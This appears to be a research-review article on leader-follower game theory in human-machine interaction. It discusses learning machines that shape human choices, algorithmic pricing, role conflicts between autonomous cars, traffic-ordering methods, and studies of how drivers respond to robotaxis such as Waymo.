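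Another group of 30 people saw a small map around the cursor, a grid of 49 dots in which lighter dots meant lower cost. Despite this extra information, their choices shifted towards the Nash outcome, and at a middle speed their costs rose.

The likely reason is that the map showed what each position would cost if the AI stayed where it was. Someone who follows the lighter dots treats the AI's action as fixed, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. The map was a fairly good guide when the AI was slow, but a fast AI reacted as soon as the person moved, so the colour at the new position differed from the one on the map. Isa and colleagues suggest that people then relied less on the map and more on the colour at the cursor. Any display that shows the cost of each option but ignores how the AI will react could have the same effect.

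### Leading with a response rule

In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a response rule, a fixed rule saying how it will react to each thing the other party might do. In the notation of the first section, with *r* for the rule, the leader solves:

> choose *r* to maximise *u*(*r*(*y*), *y*), where *y* is the follower's choice that maximises *v*(*r*(*y*), *y*)

A leader that can commit to any rule for replying does at least as well as one that can commit only to a single action, provided that ties are resolved in its favor, because committing to a single action is the same as choosing a rule that always gives the same reply.

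In the previous section's price market, suppose the faster firm's software always charges 0.5 less than its rival. At a price of *p*, the rival then sells 11.5 − *p*, so it does best to charge 5.75. The faster firm charges 5.25 and earns about 38.1, while the rival earns about 33.1. If the software had instead chosen the most profitable response to each of the rival's prices, the faster firm would have earned 33.2. Colluding and splitting the profits equally would have earned each firm only 36. The rule has to be binding, because once the rival charges 5.75, the faster firm could earn 39.4 by dropping its price to about 4.44.

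*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) analyses such rules more generally and finds that a fast algorithm can raise prices substantially, even with imperfect commitment, when the rival only maximises short-run profit and cannot collude. The firm using the algorithm can earn more than its share of collusive profits, and consumers can end up worse off than under collusion. In simulations, this happened quickly when the rival set prices by a simple learning process. A later section discusses this weakness of learning agents.

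Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment did something similar with human participants. The machine followed the rule *m* = *L* × *h*, starting with *L* = 1, which copies the cursor. Over ten rounds, it ran pairs of 20-second trials with slightly different values of *L*, compared its own cost between the trials in each pair, and adjusted *L* in the direction that lowered it. It never learned the person's cost function. In theory, *L* should approach 5/11, and both *m* and *h* should approach zero, the machine's optimum.

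The rule works by changing the person's trade-off. Near zero, raising *h* alone increases the person's cost by about 0.133 per unit, and each unit of *m* reduces it by about 0.293. When the machine moves 5/11 as far as the person does, the two effects cancel, and the bar is shortest exactly where the machine's cost is lowest.

People ended up close to that point. Their final actions and the machine's did not differ significantly from zero, but the p-values (0.07 and 0.06) were close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the final values of *L* still differed measurably from the prediction. The result held when the machine started out motionless, when its optimum was elsewhere and when the cost functions had a different shape.

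People responded well throughout to the costs they saw. Chasnov and colleagues describe the outcome as coming at the human's expense. This is true compared with a machine that simply follows, since the person's cost is 0.096 rather than 0.080, but the person still does better than in the Nash outcome, where the cost is 0.144.

The second experiment shows the risk of a more obvious strategy. The machine estimated how the person reacted to changes in *m*, adopted the best rule against those reactions and repeated the process ten times. Its estimates were accurate, but play moved towards the last row of the table, where the machine's cost is about twice what it gets by copying the cursor. Each new rule changed how the person reacted, and the machine did not take that into account. The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person, but it measured its own cost after the person had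 adapted.

The first experiment's fastest machine and the third experiment's final one are hard to tell apart on screen, because both wait for the cursor and react at once. But the machine with *L* = 1 is best responding, so the person leads, while the machine with *L* = 5/11 leads even though it never moves first. Identifying the leader requires knowing what stays fixed while the other party adapts, and whether someone chose it for its effect on that party.

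Many AI systems react in seconds but follow a rule that changes only when the developer releases a new version. Such a system leads, however responsive it seems, if users adapt to each version and the developer adjusts the next one based on results measured after they have adapted. A self-driving car with a fixed policy of not yielding to drivers who cut in leads in the same way.

A response rule can also serve the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, built a machine that varies its rule to learn what the person wants. It first keeps its number fixed and records where the person settles. It then moves in step with the person, whose choice now shows whether they would prefer the machine's number higher or lower. The machine adjusts its estimate in that direction. In the simplest version of the game, the remaining error should halve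 with each round after the first. Across 80 people in that version and 60 in versions with more dimensions, the estimates consistently converged on the person's optimum, although the machine had no access to their cost function.

### What the laboratory tasks leave out

In all of these human-machine games, the experimenters assigned the person's cost and displayed it continuously. Isa, Ratliff and Burden call this a key limitation of their study. They suggest testing the method on assisted walking, because people are known to minimise the energy they use when walking, and researchers can measure that energy.

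Real preferences may also change faster than a machine can tune its rule. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a physical tracking task in which the controller estimated ten people's objectives from their behaviour. The estimated weight they put on accuracy took about 15 seconds to level off when they tracked actively, and dropped rapidly when they became passive. The machine in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment needed ten pairs of 20-second trials to find its rule, and the person's goal stayed the same throughout.

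The actions were also simple, just one or two numbers set with a mouse or touchscreen. The 2024 study found the same shift from Nash to the human-led outcome in a simulation with 64 and 128 dimensions, but the human was also simulated. Real people already found two dimensions harder than one, and in the 2025 study they needed 25-second trials instead of 10-second ones.

Chasnov and colleagues' participants had no way of knowing that they had an opponent, which is probably the difference that matters most. They received a flat $2 and were told to shrink a bar. In the market experiments described earlier, followers gave up some of their own payoff to punish leaders who took too much. A person who knew that the bar's height depended on another party's rule might do the same, accepting a taller bar for a while so that the rule stopped benefiting that party.

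## Setting the order by rule or by inference, and what happens when both sides claim it

When one party adapts much faster than the other, the difference in speed can determine who leads. Two cars side by side on a motorway react about equally fast and have only a few seconds, so something else has to decide who leads. If nothing does, they may end up in a role conflict, in which both act as leader or both as follower.

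*Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020) works through a lane change. Car 1 is approaching a stopped vehicle from behind, and Car 2 is beside Car 1 in the next lane. Car 1 can change lanes ahead of Car 2 or slow down, and Car 2 can continue or give way. Going first is worth 1 and letting the other car go first is worth 0. Each cell lists Car 1's payoff first, and the two outcomes without numbers are undesirable for both cars.

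| | Car 2 continues | Car 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 changes lanes** | crash | 1, 0 |
| **Car 1 slows down** | 0, 1 | both held up |

Suppose Car 1's software plans as leader. If Car 1 changes lanes, Car 2's best response is to give way, and Car 1 gets a payoff of 1. If Car 1 slows down, Car 2 continues and Car 1 gets 0, so Car 1 changes lanes. Car 2's software also plans as leader. It predicts in the same way that Car 1 will slow down if Car 2 continues, so Car 2 continues. Neither plan contains a mistake, but each is half of a different Stackelberg equilibrium, and the cars crash.

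In the opposite case, each car treats the other as the leader. Car 1 slows down because it predicts that Car 2 will continue, and Car 2 gives way because it predicts that Car 1 will change lanes. This opens a gap that neither car uses.

### What happened in simulation and on model cars

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated two cars in all four combinations of leader and follower roles. They varied the starting positions by up to one and a half car lengths, stopped each run after 10 seconds, and counted failed runs, including crashes, as 10 seconds. When both cars treated Car 2 as the leader, they finished in 4.87 seconds on average, and when both treated Car 1 as the leader, in 6.25 seconds. The average was 9.89 seconds with two leaders and 10 with two followers, which means that the cars almost never succeeded in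 either case.

The cars had exact data on each other's position and speed and replanned every 0.4 seconds, but this didn't help because each new plan started from the same assumption about who was leading. Even when the cars agreed on who was leading, they could collide if Car 2 started ahead and Car 1 still tried to merge in front of it.

In the same study, 11 people used a keyboard to drive a simulated car alongside a computer-controlled one, producing more than 1,400 runs. The experimenters asked them to drive either considerately or "as if in a rush", and the other car was randomly aggressive or passive. When both were pushy, they crashed. The study could not produce mutual yielding, because the computer-controlled car changed its behaviour only once the participant was ahead of it. Because the participants were told how to drive, these runs don't show how often such crashes would happen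 on a road.

In a final set of runs, Geary and colleagues changed only what participants believed about the other car. They told each participant how its aggressiveness or passivity would compare with their own, although the car was passive every time. People who thought the other car was more aggressive than they were merged behind it, and those who thought it was less aggressive merged in front. A belief about the other side was enough to determine who went first, even when the belief was false.

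*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) reports similar tests on one-tenth-scale cars at an intersection. Each car's controller had a setting for whether that car was the leader. In the Nash setting, which had no roles, the controller chose the pair of actions that minimised a combined cost.

| Setting | What the model cars did |
|---|---|
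| One leader, one follower | The leader crossed and the follower gave way |
| Two leaders | They collided |
| Two followers | Both gave way and did not collide |
| Nash, equal distances | Both stopped and stayed stopped |
| Nash, one car 20 cm closer | The difference in position produced an order |

A car with the leader setting still gave way when the other car crossed at a constant speed and ignored everything around it, because the leader's predicted collision cost was high. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the leader went ahead, while a car with the follower or Nash setting remained stopped. The collision cost did not prevent the crash between two leaders.

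Kataria and colleagues describe the two-leader case as safe in simulation and blame the real collision on noisy estimates of position and speed, but their simulation results cast doubt on this. The centres of the two simulated cars came as close as 2.3 centimetres, whereas they stayed more than 1.2 metres apart in every other run. The cars would overlap at that distance, so unless the figure is an error, they collided in simulation too. In that case, the conflicting roles are enough to explain the collision, and better sensors would not have solved the problem.

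### Courtesy as a tie-breaker

One way to avoid role conflict is to change what the cars are trying to achieve, so that they reach the same answer whoever leads. Geary and Gouk give each driver an altruism score *α* between 0 and 1:

> effective payoff = (1 − *α*) × own payoff + *α* × the other's payoff

In the lane change, a driver prefers to go first if their altruism score is below one half, and to let the other go first if it is above. Two drivers conflict when their scores are on the same side of one half. If scores are spread evenly, 50% of pairs conflict, compared with 100% when nobody is altruistic.

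Geary and Gouk also propose a refined version, in which each driver takes the other's altruism into account. It reduces the share of conflicting pairs from 50% to 39%, but this measure counts a standoff and a crash equally. Under the simple version, both drivers insist on going first in 25% of pairs and both hold back in another 25%. Under the refined version, the two drivers never both hold back, so both insist in all of the remaining 39%, which raises the share of potential crashes from 25% to 39%. For example, if both drivers have an altruism score of 0.9, each values going first at 0.1 and letting the other go at 0.09, before a scaling factor common to both values, so both insist.

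It also requires both cars to know the payoffs and each other's scores. Two strangers on a motorway know neither.

### An outside authority picks the order

A traffic light sets the order for everyone who can see it, and so does a rule that vehicles enter a junction in order of arrival. Such rules don't account for how much delay each order causes. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) presents Branch and Play, a method that lets a regulator, such as an air traffic controller, search for the order with the lowest total cost.

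Once the order is set, planning the paths is fairly simple. The first aircraft ignores the others, the second avoids the first, the third avoids both, and so on. The regulator then scores that order by adding up all the aircraft's costs. The difficulty is the number of possible orders, which is 24 for four aircraft, 720 for six and 40,320 for eight.

Branch and Play avoids trying every order by checking incomplete ones first. Suppose there are three aircraft, and the order A, B, C has a total cost of 10. The regulator then considers putting C first and leaves the other two undecided. A and B avoid C but ignore each other, so this plan leaves out some of the manoeuvring that a full order would need. If it already costs 11, neither order starting with C can beat 10, so the search skips both. When two undecided aircraft have paths that don't collide, their relative order makes no difference,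 so the search tries only one. In simulations, this shortcut halved the average computing time.

Hu and colleagues proved that the search finds the best order if an incomplete order is never scored as worse than any full order that extends it, and if the path planner always finds the best paths. Even then, the search must try every order in the worst case. The planner they used is fast but only finds paths that no small change would improve, so it may not meet either condition. The proof therefore does not cover the version they tested, although they report that its solutions were close to the best.

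They compared it with three alternatives in simulated air traffic, using 100 random starting positions for each number of aircraft. These are the results for six aircraft:

| Method | Average time until the last aircraft arrived | Runs longer than 55 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and Play | 22.2 s | 2% |
| First come, first served | 31.8 s | 9% |
| Random order | 33.6 s | 20% |
| Nash equilibrium, no order | 50.9 s | 96% |

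A random order that everyone followed saved 17 seconds compared with no order, and choosing the best order saved another 11. With four aircraft, a random order was slightly faster than first come, first served. So most of the benefit seems to come from having any order. But the Nash method used different solving software from the other three, which may explain part of its poor result.

First come, first served can do badly in crowded airspace. In one run with eight aircraft, three of the low-priority ones had to turn around and leave the control zone to avoid the others, and the last arrival took 34.5 seconds instead of 21.8.

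Branch and Play needs a regulator that knows every vehicle's costs and can announce the order, and each vehicle has to send its planned path to those behind it. The vehicles also have to obey the order, which is harder to ensure when the best order for the group is bad for one of them. In a test with small delivery trucks, the method made a truck at a roundabout yield to two trucks that were about to enter. This went against normal traffic rules but saved the fleet time. A single company can accept that for its own trucks. If the trucks belonged to competitors, the owner of the yielding truck might refuse, or exaggerate its cost of delay to get a better place in the order, and the method cannot prevent either. Hu and colleagues also assume that vehicles affect each other only through the risk of collision.

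### Working out who leads by watching

Without a regulator, a car can try to infer the other driver's role from her behaviour. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, assume that people usually, but not always, choose the action with the higher payoff:

> probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × its payoff)

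The driver acts at random when *β* is zero and almost always picks the better action when it is large. She judges her actions against what the robot is doing if she is a follower, and against the robot's best response to them if she is a leader.

The lane change shows how the inference works. The robot is Car 1 and has started to change lanes, and a person is driving Car 2. Give a crash a payoff of −1, which is absurdly mild but keeps the numbers simple. If she sees herself as the leader, continuing is worth 1 to her, because she expects the robot to slow down, and giving way is worth 0. If she sees herself as the follower, continuing is worth −1 and giving way is still worth 0. With *β* = 1, a leader continues 73% of the time and a follower 27%. The robot starts out thinking that either role is equally likely, and then sees her continue. By Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by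 how well it predicted the observation:

> P(leader) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

If she continues again a moment later, the probability rises to 0.88.

The result depends heavily on *β*. With *β* = 0.1, the first observation raises the probability to only 0.52, while with *β* = 20 it makes the robot practically certain. Tian and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate the role and *β* together. Suppose it considers the values 0.1, 1 and 20 equally likely, and the driver continues and then gives way, which neither a consistent leader nor a consistent follower would do. The robot learns nothing about her role, but its belief in the lowest value rises from 33% to 56%, so in effect it has learned that its model doesn't describe her well.

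Tian and colleagues used these estimates to adjust a safety monitor, which takes control of the car when it predicts a collision. A standard monitor guards against everything the other driver could physically do, so it intervenes often. They tested the adjusted monitor in a simulated roundabout with simulated drivers. With drivers who fitted the model, it reduced the rate of safety overrides from 23.3 to 4.7 without any collisions. With a distracted driver who ignored the car, the estimated *β* fell and the monitor became about as cautious as the standard one, again without collisions. When the monitor used only the estimate of the role, without *β*, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. An estimate of the role alone classifies every driver as a leader or a follower, even one who is neither.

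Methods also differ in whether a role can change. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) assumes the other driver keeps the same role throughout a merge, which makes the update simpler but rules out the driver changing their mind partway through. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) lets roles adapt and accounts for cases where both parties lead or both follow.

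Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, track leadership as it changes. Their filter maintains many guesses about the state of the road and who is leading. It solves a Stackelberg game for each guess and gives more weight to the guesses whose predicted movements match what the cars do. They point out that simpler clues can mislead. A tailgating driver looks dominant, but if the driver in front slows down, confident that the tailgater won't risk a collision, the driver in front is leading.

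When one simulated car overtook another, the filter's estimate of the leader shifted from the car in front to the passing car, as most people would expect. This is weak evidence that it found the real leader, because the trajectories were scripted and the car being passed never reacted. In a separate test with a known leader, the filter first identified the wrong agent, then the right one, and then its estimate became uncertain as noise obscured the movement. Each step took about 0.8 seconds, and Khan and Fridovich-Keil put the limit for self-driving cars at 0.1 seconds.

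Inference needs no communication or authority, but it needs a good model of what the other party wants and enough time to watch them. It can fail when both sides use it. If two identical cars arrive together and both wait, each may classify the other as a follower and start moving. Once both are moving, each may reclassify the other as a leader and brake.

### Learning which order works best

A group of learning agents can also treat the order as one more thing to learn. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, use a small game to show why it matters:

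| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the row player leads with Up, the column player's best response is Left, and both get 40. If the row player leads with Down, the column player chooses Right, and both get 20. The row player therefore leads with Up. If the column player leads instead, the row player responds to either action with Down. The column player therefore chooses Right to avoid getting nothing, and both get 20.

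Each player also gets 20 when they move simultaneously, so neither gains from letting the column player lead. As in Conitzer's game, the row player gains by committing to an action it would otherwise have reason to abandon. Here the column player gains too, so both want the row player to lead, unlike the two cars in the lane change, which want different orders.

Liu and colleagues' method has two levels. The upper level chooses an order based on the current situation and can change it every few steps. The lower-level agents act in that order, each seeing what the earlier ones did. The researchers tested the method on four tasks with simulated walking and running robots, treating groups of joints as the agents. Its average rewards were 5% to 31% higher than those of HAPPO, a standard learning method for teams of agents and the closest competitor. On one task with two groups of joints, the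 method used each order about half the time, even though one order did worse when used throughout.

Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that changing the order generally changes the equilibrium. That is true of the small game but doesn't explain the robot results, because all the joints shared one reward. Agents that shared a reward, saw everything and planned perfectly would reach the best joint action in any order, because the first would choose its part and the others would complete it. The gains must therefore come from imperfect learning or limited information, which can make some orders easier to use than others.

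The method needs a training period in which the agents can try different orders, and a way to tell them which one to use. As with Branch and Play, the number of possible orders also grows. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by putting the joints into two or three groups, which they acknowledge may limit performance.

Agents that share a reward also have no reason to dispute their place in the order. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models agents with separate rewards, where a selection policy chooses a leader in each new situation. For any given policy, an equilibrium exists if the situations and actions are finite in number and the agents discount future rewards. But the model assumes that everyone, including the leader, knows how the followers will best respond. Two cars from different manufacturers meeting for the first time at a merge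 would not know this.

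## Self-driving cars as leaders and as followers

Many self-driving cars plan in two stages. The software first predicts where the surrounding cars will go, then finds a path around them, treating them as moving obstacles. A car that plans this way is a pure follower. In dense traffic, every path may cross another car's predicted position, so the car stays put, even though other drivers might have made room if it had edged forward. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) argue in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that such planning can be unsafe as well as too cautious.

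### Planning around the driver's reply

In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues reversed the roles. Their planner, as Fisac and colleagues describe it, assumes that the human driver will see the car's plan and respond with her own best path. It works out that response for each candidate plan and picks the plan whose response is best for the car. This is the leader's problem from the first section, with paths through traffic in place of single actions.

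The planner improves a plan by small adjustments, so it has to calculate how each adjustment changes the car's reward:

> change in the car's reward = direct effect of the adjustment + effect of the driver's changed response

In the quantity market, the leader produces 6 units instead of 4 because of the second term. On a motorway, the same term can favour moving towards another driver's lane before there is room, because the model predicts that she will make room.

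Fisac and colleagues object that a real driver can't see several seconds into the car's plan, and that she may try to influence the car instead of adapting to it. Their own planner has two levels. The upper level plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using simplified physics. At each step the car acts, the driver sees that action and responds, and both can act differently at the next step.

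The upper level works backwards from the final step. For every arrangement of the two cars and every action the car could take, it calculates how likely each response from the driver is. Better responses are more likely, but none is certain. It averages the car's payoff over those responses, keeps the best action and moves back one step. The result is a table of each arrangement's value to the car. The lower level then plans the steering and braking for the next half-second with realistic physics, and uses the table to determine where the car should be at the end of it.

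Fisac and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane motorway with a simulated driver. With the lower level alone, the car overtook a slower vehicle in the next lane but never merged in front of it. When it started behind the other vehicle in the same lane, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With both levels, it completed both manoeuvres. One version first drove up close behind the slower car, which gave the driver a reason to move over, and changed lanes if she didn't. Another reached almost 40 metres per second (144 km/h) while overtaking, about 5 metres per second above its target speed. The car drove this aggressively partly because its designers had given it a preference for being ahead.

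### When the driver does not respond as predicted

The same study shows two ways leading can fail. In the first, Fisac and colleagues included the term for the driver's changed response in the lower level's half-second plans. In the harder merge, the car then tried to enter the other lane before it had finished overtaking, because its plan relied on the driver making way in advance. She did not, and the two cars collided.

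In the second, they gave a one-level planner a longer horizon of two seconds and kept the assumption that the driver knew the car's path. They paired it with a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. The planner wrongly predicted at every step that she would accelerate hard, and the car had to brake abruptly to avoid hitting her.

Fisac and colleagues therefore left the term out of the short-range plan. Their car leads over a few seconds, while the driver still has time to react, but its plan does not rely on her help in the last half-second. They also varied the upper level's assumption about how reliably the driver would pick her better options. At the standard setting the car overtook, and at less than a third of that setting it stayed behind, because overtaking a driver assumed to be that unpredictable was too risky. So the same car can lead or follow depending on a single estimate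 of how reliably the driver chooses.

### A follower who reacts too late to be led

In the planners above, the driver sees the car's move and responds to it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*. They wanted to simulate realistic traffic for testing self-driving cars at intersections without lights or signs. They point out that drivers respond with a delay, so a driver choosing her action knows only what the other car did a moment ago.

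Their follower deals with this by preparing for the worst:

> follower: choose *y* to maximise the smallest *v*(*x*, *y*) over everything the leader might do
>
> leader: choose *x* to maximise *u*(*x*, *y*), given that cautious *y*

In the lane change from the previous section, Car 2, as the follower, risks a crash if it continues but at worst a delay for both cars if it gives way, so it gives way. Car 1 knows this and changes lanes. The ordinary Stackelberg model predicts the same outcome, but here the leader's move doesn't affect the follower's. Car 2 would have given way even if Car 1 had slowed down. Car 1 is only taking advantage of the caution it assumes in the other driver, and if that driver isn't cautious, Car 1 finds out too late, after it has already moved.

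Right-of-way rules determine which car leads and which follows. The car closer to the intersection leads, or the car closer to the exit if both are already inside. If that doesn't settle it, the car on the right leads, and failing that, a car going straight leads one that is turning. If none of these rules applies, both cars are followers.

The rules determine which of two cars leads, but they may not settle the order for a larger group. If four cars reach a crossroads from four directions at the same moment, each has to yield to the car on its right, so none of them is the leader. Li and colleagues note that human drivers find this situation difficult too. The cars may all wait or all get stuck in the middle.

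### Persuading a driver to give way

The planner in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* tries to change the human driver's role. It assumes that she watches the car, estimates whether it is leading or following, and tends to take the opposite role. The planner divides the next five seconds into two stages. Her role is fixed during the first stage, and she reconsiders it at the start of the second, based on how the car has just moved. The car may therefore gain by driving like a leader early on, because that makes her more likely to become a follower.

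The researchers simulated two cars approaching an intersection, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Without persuasion, a self-driving car using an ordinary leader-follower model never crossed first against a driver who started as leader, and it crossed first 97.9% of the time against one who started as follower. The next table gives results with persuasion. The second column is the actual chance that the driver switches when the other role looks more suitable, and the third is the planner's estimate of that chance.

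| Driver starts as | True chance of switching | Planner's estimate | Car crosses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

Overestimating how easily the driver switches did little harm, probably because she could reconsider repeatedly. Someone who switches 30% of the time has an 83% chance of having switched after five opportunities. Underestimating it slightly had a large effect, because the planner accepts at most a 2% risk of coming too close to the other car. An estimate of 0.95 leaves a 5% chance that she keeps going, so the car stops trying to get her to switch. In the last row, it gave way to drivers who had been ready to let it go first.

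None of these runs ended in a collision, but this offers limited reassurance because the simulations didn't include distracted drivers, such as people looking at their phones. Every simulated driver watched the car and had at least a 30% chance of switching.

A deeper weakness of the method is that the car only appears to commit. In the 12.2% of runs where a driver who started as leader still crossed first, the car must have given way, since nobody crashed. Its early assertiveness was therefore not a commitment in the sense of the first section. A driver who knew that the car would always give way could ignore that assertiveness and keep going.

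Stackelberg models remain common in this field. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes their use for motorways, merging, roundabouts and racing. But in the tests of leading described so far, the researchers simulated the other drivers with the same kinds of model that they used to plan the car's behaviour.

### The car that always gives way

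If a car will brake for anyone who gets in front of it, nobody has a reason to let it go first. Millard-Ball made this argument about pedestrians in 2018. As *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises it, a car that always yields makes taking the gap a dominant strategy for other road users, meaning their best choice in every case. The argument therefore predicts that they will exploit such cars on a large scale.

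Some invented numbers show how little doubt it takes to prevent this. Say that crossing now is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit is worth −1,000. If an approaching driver fails to stop with probability *q*, then:

> value of stepping out = (1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*q*

This is positive only if *q* is below about 0.1%. If she thinks that one driver in 500 might not stop, she waits. If she is certain the car will stop, *q* is zero and she walks. Schelling's pedestrians took a real risk when they deterred trucks by stepping in front of them. With a car that always stops, they would have the same advantage without the risk.

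The car is a follower in each encounter, but its policy is also a response rule of the kind described earlier, fixed in advance and known to everyone. This rule benefits other road users and disadvantages the passengers. The argument assumes that people can tell which cars are self-driving, that they trust the sensors, and that the car has room to stop.

### What drivers do in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for this effect in recordings that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published for researchers. The recordings date from 2021 or earlier, so they show older driving software. Each lasts about nine seconds and tracks the Waymo car and the vehicles around it. The team used software to search 25,906 recordings from motorways and main roads for cases where a human driver changed lanes in front of either the Waymo car or another human driver.

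| | In front of the Waymo | In front of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing of the car behind | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

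The typical gap was about 2 metres shorter in front of the Waymo. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the Waymo's gap would be shorter about 57% of the time. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference. Among target cars travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was 7.51 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.25 metres otherwise.

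Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for why drivers take shorter gaps in front of robotaxis. Drivers may be exploiting the robotaxi by deliberately taking gaps they would expect an attentive human to contest. Or they may have recalibrated, having learned that a robotaxi brakes smoothly and reliably enough to make a shorter gap safe. The two are hard to separate because both are best responses to a car that makes room. But if drivers have recalibrated, the shorter gaps need not cause more crashes.

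The study calculates relative speed by subtracting the speed of the car behind from the speed of the car cutting in, so a positive number means that the car in front is pulling away. At 6.9 km/h, the gap grows by almost 2 metres every second, which soon makes up for a gap that started 2 metres shorter. The study treats the speed figures as evidence of exploitation, on the grounds that drivers closed in on the Waymo faster, but by its own definition they were pulling away faster, which ordinary prudence would explain just as well.

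The smaller share of gaps under 5 metres also fits poorly with the exploitation account, because a driver who was sure that the robotaxi would always yield would have little reason to avoid the tightest gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the robotaxi's braking keeps such gaps from lasting. The difference may also arise because more of the cut-ins between human drivers happened in slow, dense traffic, where very short gaps are normal.

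A difference could appear in the data without any change in how drivers think. The Waymo keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which changes the space that drivers have to move into. The human-driven comparison cars were up to 75 metres away and may have been in denser traffic. The study also reports a median smallest distance of 12.10 metres in front of the Waymo during the lane change, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. That can't be right if both are bumper-to-bumper distances over the same manoeuvre.

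The counts also do not show whether robotaxis attract more cut-ins than human-driven cars, because each recording contains one Waymo and often many human-driven cars, and the study does not adjust for this.

Other research gives the exploitation account some support. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues (2022) in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with a self-driving car. The researchers attributed this to drivers taking advantage of the car's defensive style. The evidence as a whole makes it fairly likely that people drive somewhat differently around these cars, but it doesn't show the wholesale exploitation that would follow from Millard-Ball's argument.

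The study recommends that robotaxis keep an extra 2 metres of space. This would protect passengers from sudden braking, but it might also lead to more cut-ins because a longer gap is easier to move into. The study also discusses whether self-driving cars should vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers can't rely on them to yield. In the pedestrian example, a car that failed to stop 1% of the time would deter everyone. But if people stepped out anyway, it would hit some of them, and regulators are unlikely to accept such a mixed strategy.

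### Three policies at the same intersection

Researchers can hold the car's policy constant in an experiment, which they can't do with road recordings. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses a virtual-reality experiment that Yang and colleagues published in 2025. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City used a steering wheel and pedals to cross a four-way intersection with yield signs. The other vehicle, a self-driving car, matched their speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time.

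The car followed one of three policies. One version never yielded. Another always yielded and then crossed once the intersection was clear. The third was responsive, and used a neural network trained on pairs of human drivers to decide when to go. Adding up the trials in the study's tables shows how often the person crossed first:

| Car's policy | All trials | Car had right of way | Person had right of way |
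|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | 4% | 5% |
| Responsive | 116 of 200 (58%) | 45% | 69% |
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | 72% | 81% |

The first column also includes trials in which neither vehicle had a clear right of way.

When the car always yielded or never yielded, its policy mattered far more than the traffic rules. With the car that never yielded, people gave up their right of way in 70 of 74 trials. With the car that always yielded, they went first in 54 of the 75 trials where the car had right of way. They may have reasonably taken the car's stopping and waiting as an invitation to go, so this wasn't necessarily bullying. Right of way made the most difference with the responsive car, where having it raised people's chance of going first from 45% to 69%.

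The car that always yielded still crossed first in 48 trials. It moved only when the way was clear, so the person must have been holding back too. In such trials at the intersection with no clear right of way, people typically accelerated early, then braked and waited, then accelerated again. Broaddus and colleagues suggest that drivers who slowed down there may have been unsure what the car would do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in their review of the field, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, that a self-driving car that wavers between yielding and passing can confuse other road users and cause accidents or traffic jams.

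Broaddus and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how people's acceleration depended on the recent positions of both cars. They fitted a simple formula for each policy and scenario, using the previous three seconds of movement and a half-second reaction time, and the formulas differed between policies. In one scenario where the car went first, drivers braked as the yielding and responsive cars came close, but accelerated behind the never-yielding one because it cleared the intersection so quickly. These differences support the assumption behind the leader-type planners that a car's behaviour changes what people do. They don't show that people choose the best response, which the planners also assume, because the formulas describe what drivers did whether or not it was optimal.

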